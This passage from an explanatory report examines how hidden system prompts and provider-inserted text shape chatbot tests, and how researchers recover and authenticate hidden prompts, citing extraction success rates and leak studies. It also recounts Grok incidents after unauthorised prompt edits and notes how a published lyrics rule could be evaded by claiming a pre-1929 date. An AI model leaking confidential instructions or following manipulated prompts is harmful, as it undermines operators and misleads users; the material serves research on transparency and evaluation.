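Another reader suggested replacing the simulation's dates with today's date before every run. That would remove the contradiction but change the test each time, and Andon Labs wanted to run the same test on future models. This was partly why it had chosen a future date, since a later model might otherwise recognise the date as past. The fix would be harder for the scheduling developer, who would have to rewrite the contents of saved search results as well as their dates.

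An override wouldn't hide every clue. According to one reply, a model with web access can work out the date from what it finds, and a missing or oddly limited internet may itself be a sign of a test. A convincing internet for August 2026 would have been very hard to fake in 2025. I think the objection is correct for tests of highly capable agents, but it's a weak reason to refuse the parameter, because many tests involve no web access, and in those the inserted date may be the only contradiction.

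### Default text in open models' templates

A researcher can read the chat template of an open-weights model, and some templates contain a default system prompt. *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen models.

If the messages sent to Qwen 2.5 don't include a system message, its template adds one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." An empty string counts as a system message, so sending one keeps the default from being added.

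| Order in the input | No system message | System message containing an empty string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens a system turn | Marker that opens a system turn |
| 2 | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | Nothing |
| 3 | Marker that closes the turn | Marker that closes the turn |
| 4 | The question, between markers for a user turn | The question, between markers for a user turn |
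| 5 | Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Marker that opens the assistant's turn |

With this template, a researcher who wants no instructions has to send an empty system message, because leaving the message out produces a short neutral prompt. Other templates write a system turn only when it has text, so an empty message and a missing one give identical input. Alibaba removed the default prompt in Qwen 3, according to *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*. Anyone who compared the two generations without a system message would therefore have given the older model a prompt and the newer one none.

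The official chat template for Qwen 3.8 (2026) sets reasoning effort to "xhigh" unless the researcher chooses another level, and it does so by adding a written instruction to the prompt. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* (Guigand and Calderon-Perez, 2026) quotes the instruction, which begins "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh. Please think carefully through the task" and then asks the model to check its assumptions and consider alternatives. *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a separate set of templates, keeps the same default and places the instruction in the system block. A researcher who writes no system message and doesn't change the setting still sends the instruction.

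Guigand and Calderon-Perez distribute a replacement template that defaults to medium effort and adds no text at that level, so two people can download the same weights, supply no system prompt and test different baselines. According to the replacement's documentation, the model often reaches the token limit under the official default while it is still reasoning and returns a blank reply, but no failure rate is given. A grader in a study of sycophancy might count those blank replies as free of flattery.

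A template can also change after a model's release. bigmoyan submitted a correction for Moonshot AI, *fix-default-system-prompt*, because the original template did not add the default system prompt when there were no earlier messages. Researchers who downloaded the model before the correction could have run a different baseline from those who downloaded it afterwards, even with identical code.

### What OpenAI publishes for gpt-oss

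OpenAI explains most fully for gpt-oss how its own text is kept separate from the developer's. Its recommended basic system message gives the model's identity ("You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI."), the knowledge cutoff, the current date, the reasoning effort and the channels the model may write in, which keep its reasoning separate from its final answer.

OpenAI advises developers to leave the identity line unchanged and to put any other persona in the developer message. If a researcher omits the developer message but keeps the recommended system message, the model still receives an identity and a date. The format requires neither message, and OpenAI's simplest example has only a user's question and the opening of the reply. A baseline can therefore omit both messages, although OpenAI recommends staying close to its standard system message for the best performance.

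The format also makes the GPT-5 reports easier to understand, because it shows that a separate message containing a date is an ordinary part of OpenAI's design. OpenAI designed the format to resemble one of its commercial APIs, and the text Hughes recovered has the same line about channels. OpenAI had already published that line, so the match doesn't authenticate the rest of his text.

### Checking a request for inserted text

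A researcher using an open model can render the chat template locally and read the result. Hugging Face's `apply_chat_template` function does this and can return text instead of token numbers. The check must use the same messages, tools and reasoning setting as the experiment, and it fails if a different program builds the prompt during the experiment. For example, vLLM, a program for serving open models, builds the gpt-oss system message in its own *harmony_utils* code and has a switch that moves the developer's instructions into that message. Researchers can avoid this problem by logging the tokens that the serving program passes to the model, but they usually can't do so on somebody else's server.

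On a hosted API, the researcher can ask for something that only inserted text could supply. The date works well if the request contains no date and no tools. Asking on several days rules out a lucky guess, and asking when the local and UTC dates differ, as in the Bogotá test, helps to show where the date came from. A correct answer establishes that something was inserted, but a wrong answer or a refusal shows very little, because the provider may have inserted instructions on tone without a date, or told the model not to discuss its instructions.

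The token count offers a check that doesn't depend on the model's answer. Most APIs report how many input tokens they processed. If R is the reported number, L the number in the researcher's own text and w the number of template markers, then the length of the inserted text is

h = R − L − w

In the Bogotá test, R was 61 without web search. The two messages contain very roughly 40 tokens, and the gpt-oss format would add about 10 markers. That leaves around 10 tokens, enough for a line with a date but not for paragraphs on verbosity and tone. With web search attached, R rose to 4,497. OpenAI added the extra 4,436 tokens, and calculating that number doesn't require estimating L or w. Much of the added text presumably describes the tool, but the count shows only the text's length.

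The calculation needs the right tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and not every provider publishes one. A more serious weakness is that a provider can leave its own text out of the reported count. The date question can expose this: if a model answers with the correct date but the count is too low to include it, the count omits at least some inserted text. A small h on that service is then not evidence that the prompt is empty.

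A researcher who finds inserted text on a hosted API often can't remove it, but can alternate requests with and without Harbour's prompt over the same hours, so that a new date or an unannounced revision affects both conditions about equally. Running one condition this week and the other next week would mix any such change into the estimated effect of Harbour's prompt.

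## What chat services show and hide about their system prompts

Researchers who use an API write the system prompt themselves and only have to account for what the provider adds, whereas on a consumer website the provider has already written the prompt and visitors can't remove it. An outsider who studied Harbour through its app could ask the candle question a thousand times without learning that the operator had told the model to encourage people's plans. How much outsiders can find out about a system prompt varies between companies and between products from the same company.

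### Three kinds of web interface

Developer consoles, such as OpenAI's Playground and Google AI Studio, give researchers the most control. Developers use these web pages to try out a model before building on it. A console looks much like a chat service but has a field for the system prompt. It works through the API, so leaving the field empty gives a baseline with no system prompt except any text the provider inserts. A result from AI Studio is therefore evidence about a Gemini model under the tester's own prompt, and it may not hold for the Gemini app.

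Consumer chat services have no field for setting the system prompt, so a researcher depends on what the provider publishes. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their chat services. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba were all rated "no transparency". Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and read its chat template, but neither shows which instructions DeepSeek puts before a conversation on its own website.

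In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems, but the institute's entry for xAI conflicts with that claim. He may have discounted xAI because of gaps in its record that he had documented in 2025.

Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* shows that coding tools differ again in what they disclose. The chat entries below for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek date from November 2025.

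| Provider | Consumer chat service | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude: part of the prompt published | Claude Code: unpublished |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT: unpublished | Codex CLI: published with the source code |
| Google | Gemini: unpublished | Gemini CLI: published with the source code |
| xAI | Grok: published on GitHub | Not compared |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek's chatbot: unpublished | Not compared |

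OpenAI and Google publish the prompts of their coding tools but not those of their chatbots. Anthropic publishes its chatbot prompts and keeps the prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, private. The public learned from the published prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that OpenAI had told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. A prompt is also harder to keep secret when the tool runs on the user's own computer, because the user can record the requests it sends. Mario Zechner wrote a program that does this for Claude Code.

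xAI's repository includes one item that would have saved the people investigating GPT-5 a lot of trouble. According to the Future of Life Institute, it contains the text that xAI itself puts in front of API requests to Grok models. If that text is current, a researcher who sends no system prompt to Grok can look up what the model received anyway.

### Anthropic's published prompts since August 2024

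Anthropic's record is the longer of the two. Amanda Askell explained the Claude 3 prompt in public in March 2024, and the company began formally publishing its prompts that August. Willison (2024) reports in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first release covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompts dated 12 July. Anthropic promised to add later changes, and the archive now has separate entries even for revisions made without a new model, such as the January 2026 update to the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5.

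Anthropic kept its system prompts on a single page for two years, but by 2 September 2026 it had moved them to one page per model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed the move when he compared Claude Fable 5.1's prompt with its predecessor's. The new prompt included a long new section telling the model not to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books. He doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics had broken within days of the change. Anyone who used claude.ai that week to test how readily the model recites copyrighted text would have been testing the new section as well as the model's weights.

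The prompts also supply facts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the entry of 9 November, describes how the company suspended access to two models in June 2026 to comply with export controls and restored it on 1 July. These events came after Claude's training data ends, and according to the prompt, Claude knows about them only from this text. A tester who asked Opus 5 about the suspension on claude.ai and then through the API, with no system prompt or search tool, should expect different answers even if both routes use the same checkpoint.

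The same prompt would apply to the candle seller. It instructs Claude to answer financial questions with the facts a person needs to make a decision, rather than a confident recommendation, and to be warm while remaining willing to push back. If Claude neither encouraged nor discouraged the plan, a researcher who had read the prompt would have a possible explanation, but would still need to run the model with and without those lines to test it.

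### What the published text leaves out

According to a notice now on Anthropic's system prompt pages, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models and uses it only in "some chats" without web search. It does not publish its other versions, including those for chats with search, so readers can't assume that a given chat used the published prompt.

Turning web search off rules out the versions written for search, but it doesn't guarantee the published one, because the notice refers to "some chats". Readers can't tell from the notice which version a particular chat has. A study that reports "claude.ai, with the published system prompt" therefore assumes something that Anthropic's documentation doesn't support.

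This caveat is fairly recent. Anthropic's single-page archive lacked it when the newest entry was the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026. Another Anthropic notice, which refers to separate pages for each model, also lacked it. Readers of the earlier notices could reasonably have taken the published text for the whole core prompt. It isn't clear whether they were wrong at the time or Anthropic began using several versions of the prompt later.

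The word "core" is a second limit, since other text can join the core prompt in a chat.

| What can reach the model on claude.ai | What Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|
| The core prompt used in some chats without web search | The text, with a placeholder for the date and time |
| Other versions of the core prompt | Nothing |
| Descriptions of tools and rules for using them | Nothing on these pages |
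| Reminders that Anthropic sends during a conversation | Six names, such as "cyber_warning" |
| The user's preferences, writing style and memories | The existence of these settings |

Willison found a case in which leaving out some blocks made the published prompt misleading. The prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 omits this, and a summary he generated with another model described the old procedure as replaced. But when he asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model gave detailed rules for ending a conversation and attributed them to a block that follows the core prompt. It also listed other blocks covering memory, past chats, citations and file creation.

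A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, and Willison seems to have accepted this one rather readily. But the account fits what he found in May 2025, when the published prompts for Claude 4 left out the tool instructions that users had already extracted. If the account is right, Anthropic moved the rule and changed it slightly, and anyone comparing the two published prompts would wrongly conclude that the company had dropped it.

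The reminders also complicate tests, because they can change the instructions partway through a chat. Anthropic can send one when an automatic classifier flags a message, and it attaches the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message. Two conversations that begin with the same system prompt may therefore contain different instructions by the tenth message if, for example, only one of them touched on hacking.

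The model can change as well. According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic redirects some queries from people who selected Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 to Opus 5 as a safeguard. The prompt gives Anthropic's estimate that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure won't hold for a study of cybersecurity questions, which are among those the safeguard is meant to redirect.

Revisions to the claude.ai prompt don't apply to the API, but the notice doesn't address whether API requests contain any text from Anthropic. Anthropic found that both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai prompt than through the API with no system prompt.

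### The changes to Grok's prompt

xAI started publishing its prompts after two embarrassments. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, of spreading misinformation. Users discovered it because Grok displayed the instruction when they asked it about misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that the employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected, so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the employee as a former member of OpenAI. (Both heise and the Future of Life Institute date the episode to 2024, a year too early.)

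In May, users noticed the effects of a change to Grok's system prompt because the answers were so obviously out of place. For several hours on a Wednesday, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users might have missed a subtler edit. If Harbour's operator deleted "Encourage the user's plans" overnight, each customer would see a slightly less encouraging reply and have nothing to compare it with.

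xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, but didn't explain how one person had been able to make it. The company promised a review before employees could alter prompts, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. heise looked at the first published versions and found mostly technical instructions, with nothing that appeared to steer the content of answers.

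In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison looked for a cause in the public repository of Grok's prompts and suspected a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI then blamed different wording, including an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison checked the repository's history and found that the published prompts had never included this wording.

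So the repository didn't match the service, at least during the incident. A careful reader also used it to find a cause that the company didn't name. Willison urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because the manual process was clearly failing.

Even the published text of Grok's prompt changed quickly that month. *Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July. On 15 July, it removed a passage about dry humour and vulgarity and told Grok to answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. A researcher who pooled Grok's answers from those seven days would have combined answers given under at least three different prompts.

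It's also doubtful that the prompt alone explains the July episode. The programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small edit to the prompt couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's model must have been unusually easy to push. Testing for this interaction between model and prompt would require the two-by-two design described earlier, with Grok and another model each run with and without the offending lines. Web search was a third source of trouble. xAI reported that Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler joke from other people's posts. xAI responded by adding another instruction, quoted in Willison (2025), that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

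The repository was still public in autumn 2026, and xAI describes it as holding the prompts for its chat assistant and for the Grok account on X. This doesn't show that the files match what runs on grok.com today. The best evidence is still the July 2025 comparison, which found that they didn't match then. The files are also templates, with gaps that the software fills in when a chat begins, so even an up-to-date repository wouldn't give the exact prompt used in any one conversation.

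### Settings that add instructions

Most chat services let users add their own instructions. ChatGPT has a box for custom instructions, and Claude has one for preferences and a separate choice of writing styles. Some services offer ready-made personalities. Neumann and colleagues point out that these settings add text without changing the provider's prompt. The added text also ranks below that prompt, so a user's instruction to "be blunt with me" may not be followed if the two conflict.

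Users can see what they typed into such a box, but a ready-made option usually shows them only its name. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature ran on custom system instructions written with teachers, and it described the aims of those instructions without printing the text. A student who turns on study mode has therefore chosen a system prompt they can't read. The name of the mode belongs in a researcher's description of the test condition, along with the name of the model.

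Memory is easier to overlook because the user doesn't have to write anything. Claude can generate memories from past chats and use them in new ones. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 state that this feature is on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts and off by default for Team and Enterprise accounts. Two colleagues testing claude.ai, one on a personal plan and one on the company's, could therefore get different results without changing any settings. Users can inspect and delete these memories, which exclude topics such as health unless the user opts in.

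Memory can also make the statistics wrong. The earlier calculation for Harbour assumed that the 200 answers were independent. If a tester asks 200 questions about risky life plans from one account with memory on, the chatbot's memory may come to describe a very impulsive person, and later answers will depend on earlier questions. Turning memory off, clearing preferences and selecting the default style removes as much of the visible input as a consumer interface allows, but leaves the provider's part unchanged.

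### Why companies keep prompts secret

Providers have some decent reasons to keep system prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues list four: protecting proprietary methods, making it harder to insert hostile instructions into a conversation, keeping safeguards consistent, and stopping users from finding ways around them. Some companies also advise developers to have their chatbots politely decline to reveal the prompt.

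The worry about safeguards is partly justified, because a published rule shows exactly where its limits are. Fable 5.1's prompt allows Claude to reproduce songs and poems first published before 1929, so a user who has read it knows to claim a pre-1929 date for a newer song. But Anthropic also instructs Claude in the same passage to rely on what it knows about a work's date and to decline when unsure, so the rule is meant to work even when the person trying to evade it knows the wording. Not every safeguard can be written this way. A list of phrases that trigger a warning, for example, would lose most of its value as soon as it was published.

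Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because users often extract prompts anyway, with varying accuracy. An imperfect copy is enough for a determined attacker but not for a researcher who needs the exact text as a baseline, so keeping a prompt secret may hurt honest users more than attackers. Protecting proprietary methods is a stronger reason for secrecy. Study mode, for example, was a product feature made largely of written instructions, which a competitor could have copied in minutes.

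Disclosure helps outsiders assign responsibility and notice when an instruction changes. In the February incident at xAI, for example, outsiders could read the sentence, and the company had to answer for it within days. But Neumann and colleagues concede that disclosing the text may not reveal its effects.

### What users want to see

For the same study, the researchers gathered 1,309 system prompts to find out what they contain. Because system prompts are often kept secret, only 32 came from official sources, while 1,107 came from narrow custom chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners. The researchers sorted the instructions into seven topics, including the chatbot's role, style, values and safety rules. They then showed examples to 109 users and asked what they thought.

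Only 12% had not known that such instructions existed. When asked whether they wanted transparency, 67.9% said they definitely did, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% said they didn't. The study's headline figure of 89% combines the first two groups. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026), a news item from the researchers' own institute, reports that 89% "wanted greater transparency", which slightly overstates the second group's answer. Many in that group wanted to see the prompt when a chatbot handled sensitive data, gave legal, medical or financial advice, or refused an innocent request, but didn't much care otherwise.

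About 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid argument against publication, and 57% accepted the potential for misuse. Most still wanted transparency, but they disagreed about its form. The complete prompt was the most popular option, with only 27% of the choices, compared with 23% for a summary. A summary may suit someone who wants to know roughly what a chatbot has been told to do, but it's of little use as a known baseline because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

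With 109 people, the margin of error on the 67.9% is about 9 points, assuming a random sample. But these participants all answered in English, and 44% used AI every day. They had also just read an explanation of system prompts with real examples, which probably made the subject seem more important than it does to someone using a chatbot for an everyday task, and saying yes required no effort. The survey is good evidence that interested users who know about system prompts would like access to them, but it doesn't measure how many would ever read one.

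### Rules that require disclosure

The clearest written requirement to provide system prompts is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Under Measure 7.1, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories write a report on each model that describes how they intend it to operate, including by "providing the system prompt".

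The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so a company can meet the requirement without showing the public anything. OpenAI and Google have both signed the code, but neither was publishing its chatbot's prompt when the institute compared companies a few months later. The measure also refers to a single system prompt, while Anthropic uses several versions for one model. The wording doesn't specify which version the regulator should get, or whether tool instructions and reminders count.

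Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions require vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes. Federal procurement in the United States has a similar but looser requirement. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy, including openness about ideological judgements built into a model. It instructed the White House budget office to write guidance that lets vendors satisfy this condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. A vendor could therefore disclose its evaluations but not its system prompt, and anything it discloses goes to the agency buying the model.

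## Recovering a hidden system prompt and judging whether the text is genuine

Outsiders can often get a chatbot to repeat a system prompt that its provider keeps private. But a model can also invent a convincing system prompt, and a user can't tell a real one from an invented one just by reading it.

### Why a model can repeat its prompt or invent one

A model receives the system prompt in the same sequence of tokens as the user's message, so it can copy the prompt into a reply as it can copy any pasted text. The provider may train or instruct the model to keep the prompt confidential, but the text is still in the input.

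A model generates its answer about its own instructions rather than printing them from a log, and both its training and the system prompt influence that answer. The training data probably include many examples of prompts, so a model with no system prompt can still produce text that reads like one when asked about its instructions.

If someone asks Harbour for its instructions, it might return the three sentences in its prompt. It might instead return "Be supportive and keep answers brief", which has the gist but omits the 60-word limit. Or it might return the three sentences plus "Never give financial advice", a sensible rule for such a service but not one in the prompt. A researcher who used this last version as a known baseline would be testing a prompt that Harbour's customers never get.

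### How often recovery succeeds

Early evidence was mostly anecdotal, because people who claimed to have recovered a prompt rarely had the original to compare it with. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, were the first to measure prompt recovery systematically, by hiding prompts they already knew. They took 500 from a set of instructions written by a language model, 200 from opening messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 from a public list of role descriptions, such as one for a food critic. They tried to recover these from 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

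They scored each guess in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the guess, so a changed capital letter was enough to fail. For an approximate match, they found the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the prompt p and the guess g, allowing gaps, and required

length of the common sequence / length of p ≥ 0.9

The table gives the average success rates over the three sources for four of the models.

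| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |

The approximate rates for all 11 models lay between those of Alpaca and the largest Llama. They show that hidden prompts are hard to keep secret, but an approximate match may not be good enough for a baseline. One hidden prompt told the model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The recovered text said only "greater than 0.5", but it counted as an approximate match because it contained 90.9% of the prompt's tokens. The score also doesn't penalise additions, so another guess passed even though it added an instruction to write a program.

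These rates may not apply to a modern chat service. The hidden prompts in the experiment were mostly short, whereas a modern service's prompt can run to thousands of words, and the main tests included no defences. Two 2026 papers, *Just Ask* by Zheng, Wu and colleagues and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, found that most of the models they tested disclosed at least some of their hidden instructions.

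### Estimating whether a recovered text is the real prompt

On a real service, testers don't have the original prompt to compare with the recovered text, so Zhang and colleagues built an estimator that checks whether separate conversations produce the same text. If they do, the model is less likely to have made it up.

They began by collecting several candidate texts for each hidden prompt, each from a fresh conversation. Using prompts set aside for development, they then trained a second, smaller language model on 16,000 examples. Each example contained one candidate followed by the others for the same prompt, and the smaller model learned to predict how much of the true prompt the first candidate contained. For a new prompt, where the truth is unknown, the estimated confidence in candidate eᵢ is

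P(eᵢ) = average over orderings π of f(eᵢ | π(the other candidates))

where f is the smaller model's prediction. The averaging, over eight random orderings, keeps the result from depending on which candidate happens to come second or third. The final guess is the candidate with the highest P, and the researchers treated a value above 90% as a sign of success.

Precision, the share of accepted guesses that are correct, was above 90% on all three sources for the highlighted models, except Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%.

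An estimator's precision, the share of accepted texts that are genuine, depends partly on how often recovery works. For example, an estimator might accept 80% of genuine texts and 5% of false ones. If 90 of every 100 recovered texts are genuine, it accepts 72 genuine texts and, on average, half a false one, so its precision is about 99%. If only 20 are genuine, it accepts 16 genuine texts and 4 false ones, and its precision falls to 80%. A service that resists disclosure, or has no prompt to disclose, could resemble the second case.

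The researchers also tried to recover prompts from production chatbots. The text they recovered from Claude 3 Sonnet closely resembled the prompt Anthropic had published days earlier, but it lacked three sentences and had one extra. They thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in between, which is plausible because separate recoveries had the same differences, but they couldn't confirm it.

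They also describe their recoveries from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, as consistent. The four recovered texts open with similar descriptions of Bard, but two go on to list commitments, such as following instructions thoughtfully, while the other two list abilities, such as translation. I accept them as evidence of roughly what Bard's prompt contained, but not of its wording.

### Evidence for and against a recovered text

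Getting the same text in several fresh sessions is the easiest evidence to collect, and it rules out a one-off invention or anything left over from earlier in the same chat. Repeating the attempt from a second account, with memory and custom instructions off, also guards against mistaking one user's settings for the provider's prompt. Neither check rules out a decoy, because a planted text would repeat as reliably as a real one. TechBriefly's *gpt 5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) notes that an alleged prompt for GPT-5 could be partial, outdated or deliberately planted.

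Specific facts in a recovered text are better evidence that it is genuine than general instructions are. Almost any chatbot's prompt might tell it to be helpful and honest, so finding those words means little. Today's date, the name of a feature launched last week or an odd numerical setting is harder to guess. Willison's check on GPT-5's "oververbosity" setting relied on such a number. Harbour's 60-word limit is a good check because a researcher can count the words in its ordinary replies.

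Two published copies of a prompt count as separate evidence only if two people recovered the text independently. Dataconomy's *reddit post claims gpt 5 system prompt leak* (2025) reports that the alleged GPT-5 prompt appeared on GitHub a day before it appeared on Reddit. The Reddit user may have recovered it independently or copied it, and readers can't tell which without an account of how each person obtained the text.

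Agreement with an official version is stronger evidence that a leaked prompt is genuine, but only for the part the official version covers. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) compared five published Anthropic prompts with leaked texts for the same models. They measured how many of the five-word runs in the published text also appeared in the leaked one.

| Model | Published text | Leaked text | Published runs found in the leak |
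|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 words | 14,190 words | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 words | 21,177 words | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 words | 24,784 words | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 words | 23,425 words | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 words | 17,501 words | 88% |

Four of the leaks contain most of the published text, so someone probably either recovered them from the real product or started from Anthropic's own page. The comparison can't show which, and it doesn't test the roughly 17,000 other words in an average leak. Most of those words are about tools, which Anthropic leaves out of its published prompts. The low figure for Sonnet 4.6 doesn't prove that leak is false, because the leak may come from a version Anthropic didn't publish.

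### When the model may have seen the prompt in training

Repeated agreement is much weaker evidence if the model could have learned the text in training. Let a be the chance that a fresh session repeats a given text when it is the real prompt, and b the chance when it isn't. If the sessions are otherwise independent, n further sessions that all agree change the odds that the text is genuine as follows:

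odds after = odds before × (a / b)ⁿ

Suppose a model returns a given text in 80% of sessions when that text is its real system prompt. If the text isn't real and the model has to invent it afresh each time, it might return the same text in only 5% of sessions, so three agreeing sessions multiply the odds that the text is genuine by about 4,000. But if the model has memorised a prompt that circulated online, it may repeat that prompt in 70% of sessions even if the provider no longer uses it. Three agreeing sessions then multiply the odds by only 1.5. Using more accounts doesn't help, because they all reach the same model weights.

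Zheng and colleagues asked 41 commercial models about their instructions, and 11 named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. Six of the 11 never named the right developer, even when asked repeatedly. The researchers attribute the errors to text from other companies' models in the training data.

Their own measure of success also relies on agreement, scoring how similar in meaning a model's answers are across attempts. They acknowledge that without the original prompt this measures agreement rather than accuracy. In controlled tests, agreement and similarity to the true prompt rose together during a conversation, with a correlation of 0.94. But those tests all had a real prompt to find, while some of the 41 models, which they reached through an API, may have had no operator's prompt at all. Only 2% of the recovered texts were verbatim, and 68% contained little more than a basic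 identity and generic guidelines, which a model could have produced from training alone.

The alleged GPT-5 prompt may be another example. It gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff, the same wrong date that GPT-5.4 later gave for itself. The alleged prompt had been online for about three weeks when GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model could have learned the date from copies of the leak rather than from an OpenAI prompt.

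Dates can help separate these explanations. A model can't have memorised a prompt that first appeared after its training data end, so agreement on such a text regains most of its weight as evidence. A researcher can also ask the same checkpoint for its instructions through an API with no system prompt. If the model produces the text there too, the text probably comes from the weights or from something the provider inserts in both the API and the app, so its appearance in the app is poor evidence about the app's own prompt.

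### Public collections of recovered prompts

Several people maintain collections of recovered prompts on GitHub, and researchers increasingly use these instead of recovering prompts themselves. Patsakis and colleagues merged four collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 companies. Only 31 were official publications, all from Anthropic. They could not verify the accuracy, completeness or date of the other 376. Of the full set, 341 had no close duplicate in another collection.

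In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried harder to authenticate the 88 prompts they took from six collections. The maintainers, when asked, said they checked submissions by comparing recoveries from separate chats and judging whether the text was plausible for the product. The researchers then looked in the other collections for prompts from the same product and found them for 50 of the 88. Of these, 22 overlapped by more than 70% and only 8 were practically identical. For the other 38, the researchers had to rely on the maintainers' checks.

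The researchers argue that high overlap confirms that a text is genuine, but that low overlap doesn't count against it, because copies differ for innocent reasons. This makes the test rather one-sided. Overlap would also be high if one maintainer had copied from another.

Copies of a prompt can also differ for innocent reasons, which matter to anyone who wants a baseline. Some collections omit tool definitions. One copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while another, with the full tool descriptions, has 237,000. Two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26.1%, because people had recovered them on different dates and with different tools switched on. A copy may also omit the account's plan, memory and custom instructions, so a researcher cannot tell whether a sentence applied to everyone or to one user.

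Collections of leaked prompts are especially unreliable as a history of a prompt. In Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, additions and removals totalled about 1,300 words per release. In a chain of leaked Claude prompts, the figure was about 15,000. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable records rather than to Anthropic rewriting its prompts that heavily. Part of it must also come from tool instructions, which the published chain omits. A researcher who used the leaked chain to date a change in Claude's behaviour could easily attribute the change to a revision that never happened.

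A prompt collection's popularity doesn't show whether its text is accurate. Neumann and colleagues chose community collections by their GitHub stars, which suited a study of the prompts people circulate. They kept the collections separate from official sources, and anyone building a baseline should do the same.

### Terms of service and asking the provider

Before trying to recover a prompt, a researcher should read the terms of service that apply to the account at the time of the study, since terms differ between providers and can change. A researcher who breaches them could lose the account halfway through an experiment. Researchers can avoid a new extraction by using a public collection, as Lin and colleagues and Patsakis and colleagues did, but they still need to check whether the text is accurate and whether they may republish it.

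Recovered prompts may also contain database passwords or keys for other services, as OWASP, a software security organisation, warns in its guidance *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. Researchers who find such credentials should report them privately to the operator and remove them from anything they share.

Asking the provider is often a better first step than trying to recover the prompt. Harbour's operator could supply the exact text, the dates it changed and the differences between free and paid accounts, which even repeated recoveries would not reliably establish. A company that won't release a prompt may still confirm or correct one sentence, as OpenAI did when developers asked about the text it was adding for GPT-4o mini.

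Lin and colleagues propose a more formal arrangement, in which developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch and the public sees only whether a product passed. Auditors could identify instructions that harm users without publishing the prompt, but this wouldn't give other researchers a text to use as a baseline.

A provider's answer about a recovered prompt can also be wrong or incomplete, as xAI's public repository was in July 2025, so the request should specify the product, date and type of account. If the provider refuses to answer, a researcher can still run the recovered text through the API and test statistically whether the responses match the app's, while labelling the text as unverified in the study.

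## Testing statistically whether a given system prompt is in use

A researcher who has a published or recovered candidate for Harbour's system prompt can check it without asking the chatbot about its instructions. They ask Harbour's app ordinary questions, then ask the same model the same questions through the API, with the candidate as the system prompt. If Harbour uses the candidate and everything else matches, the two sets of answers should look as if they came from the same source.

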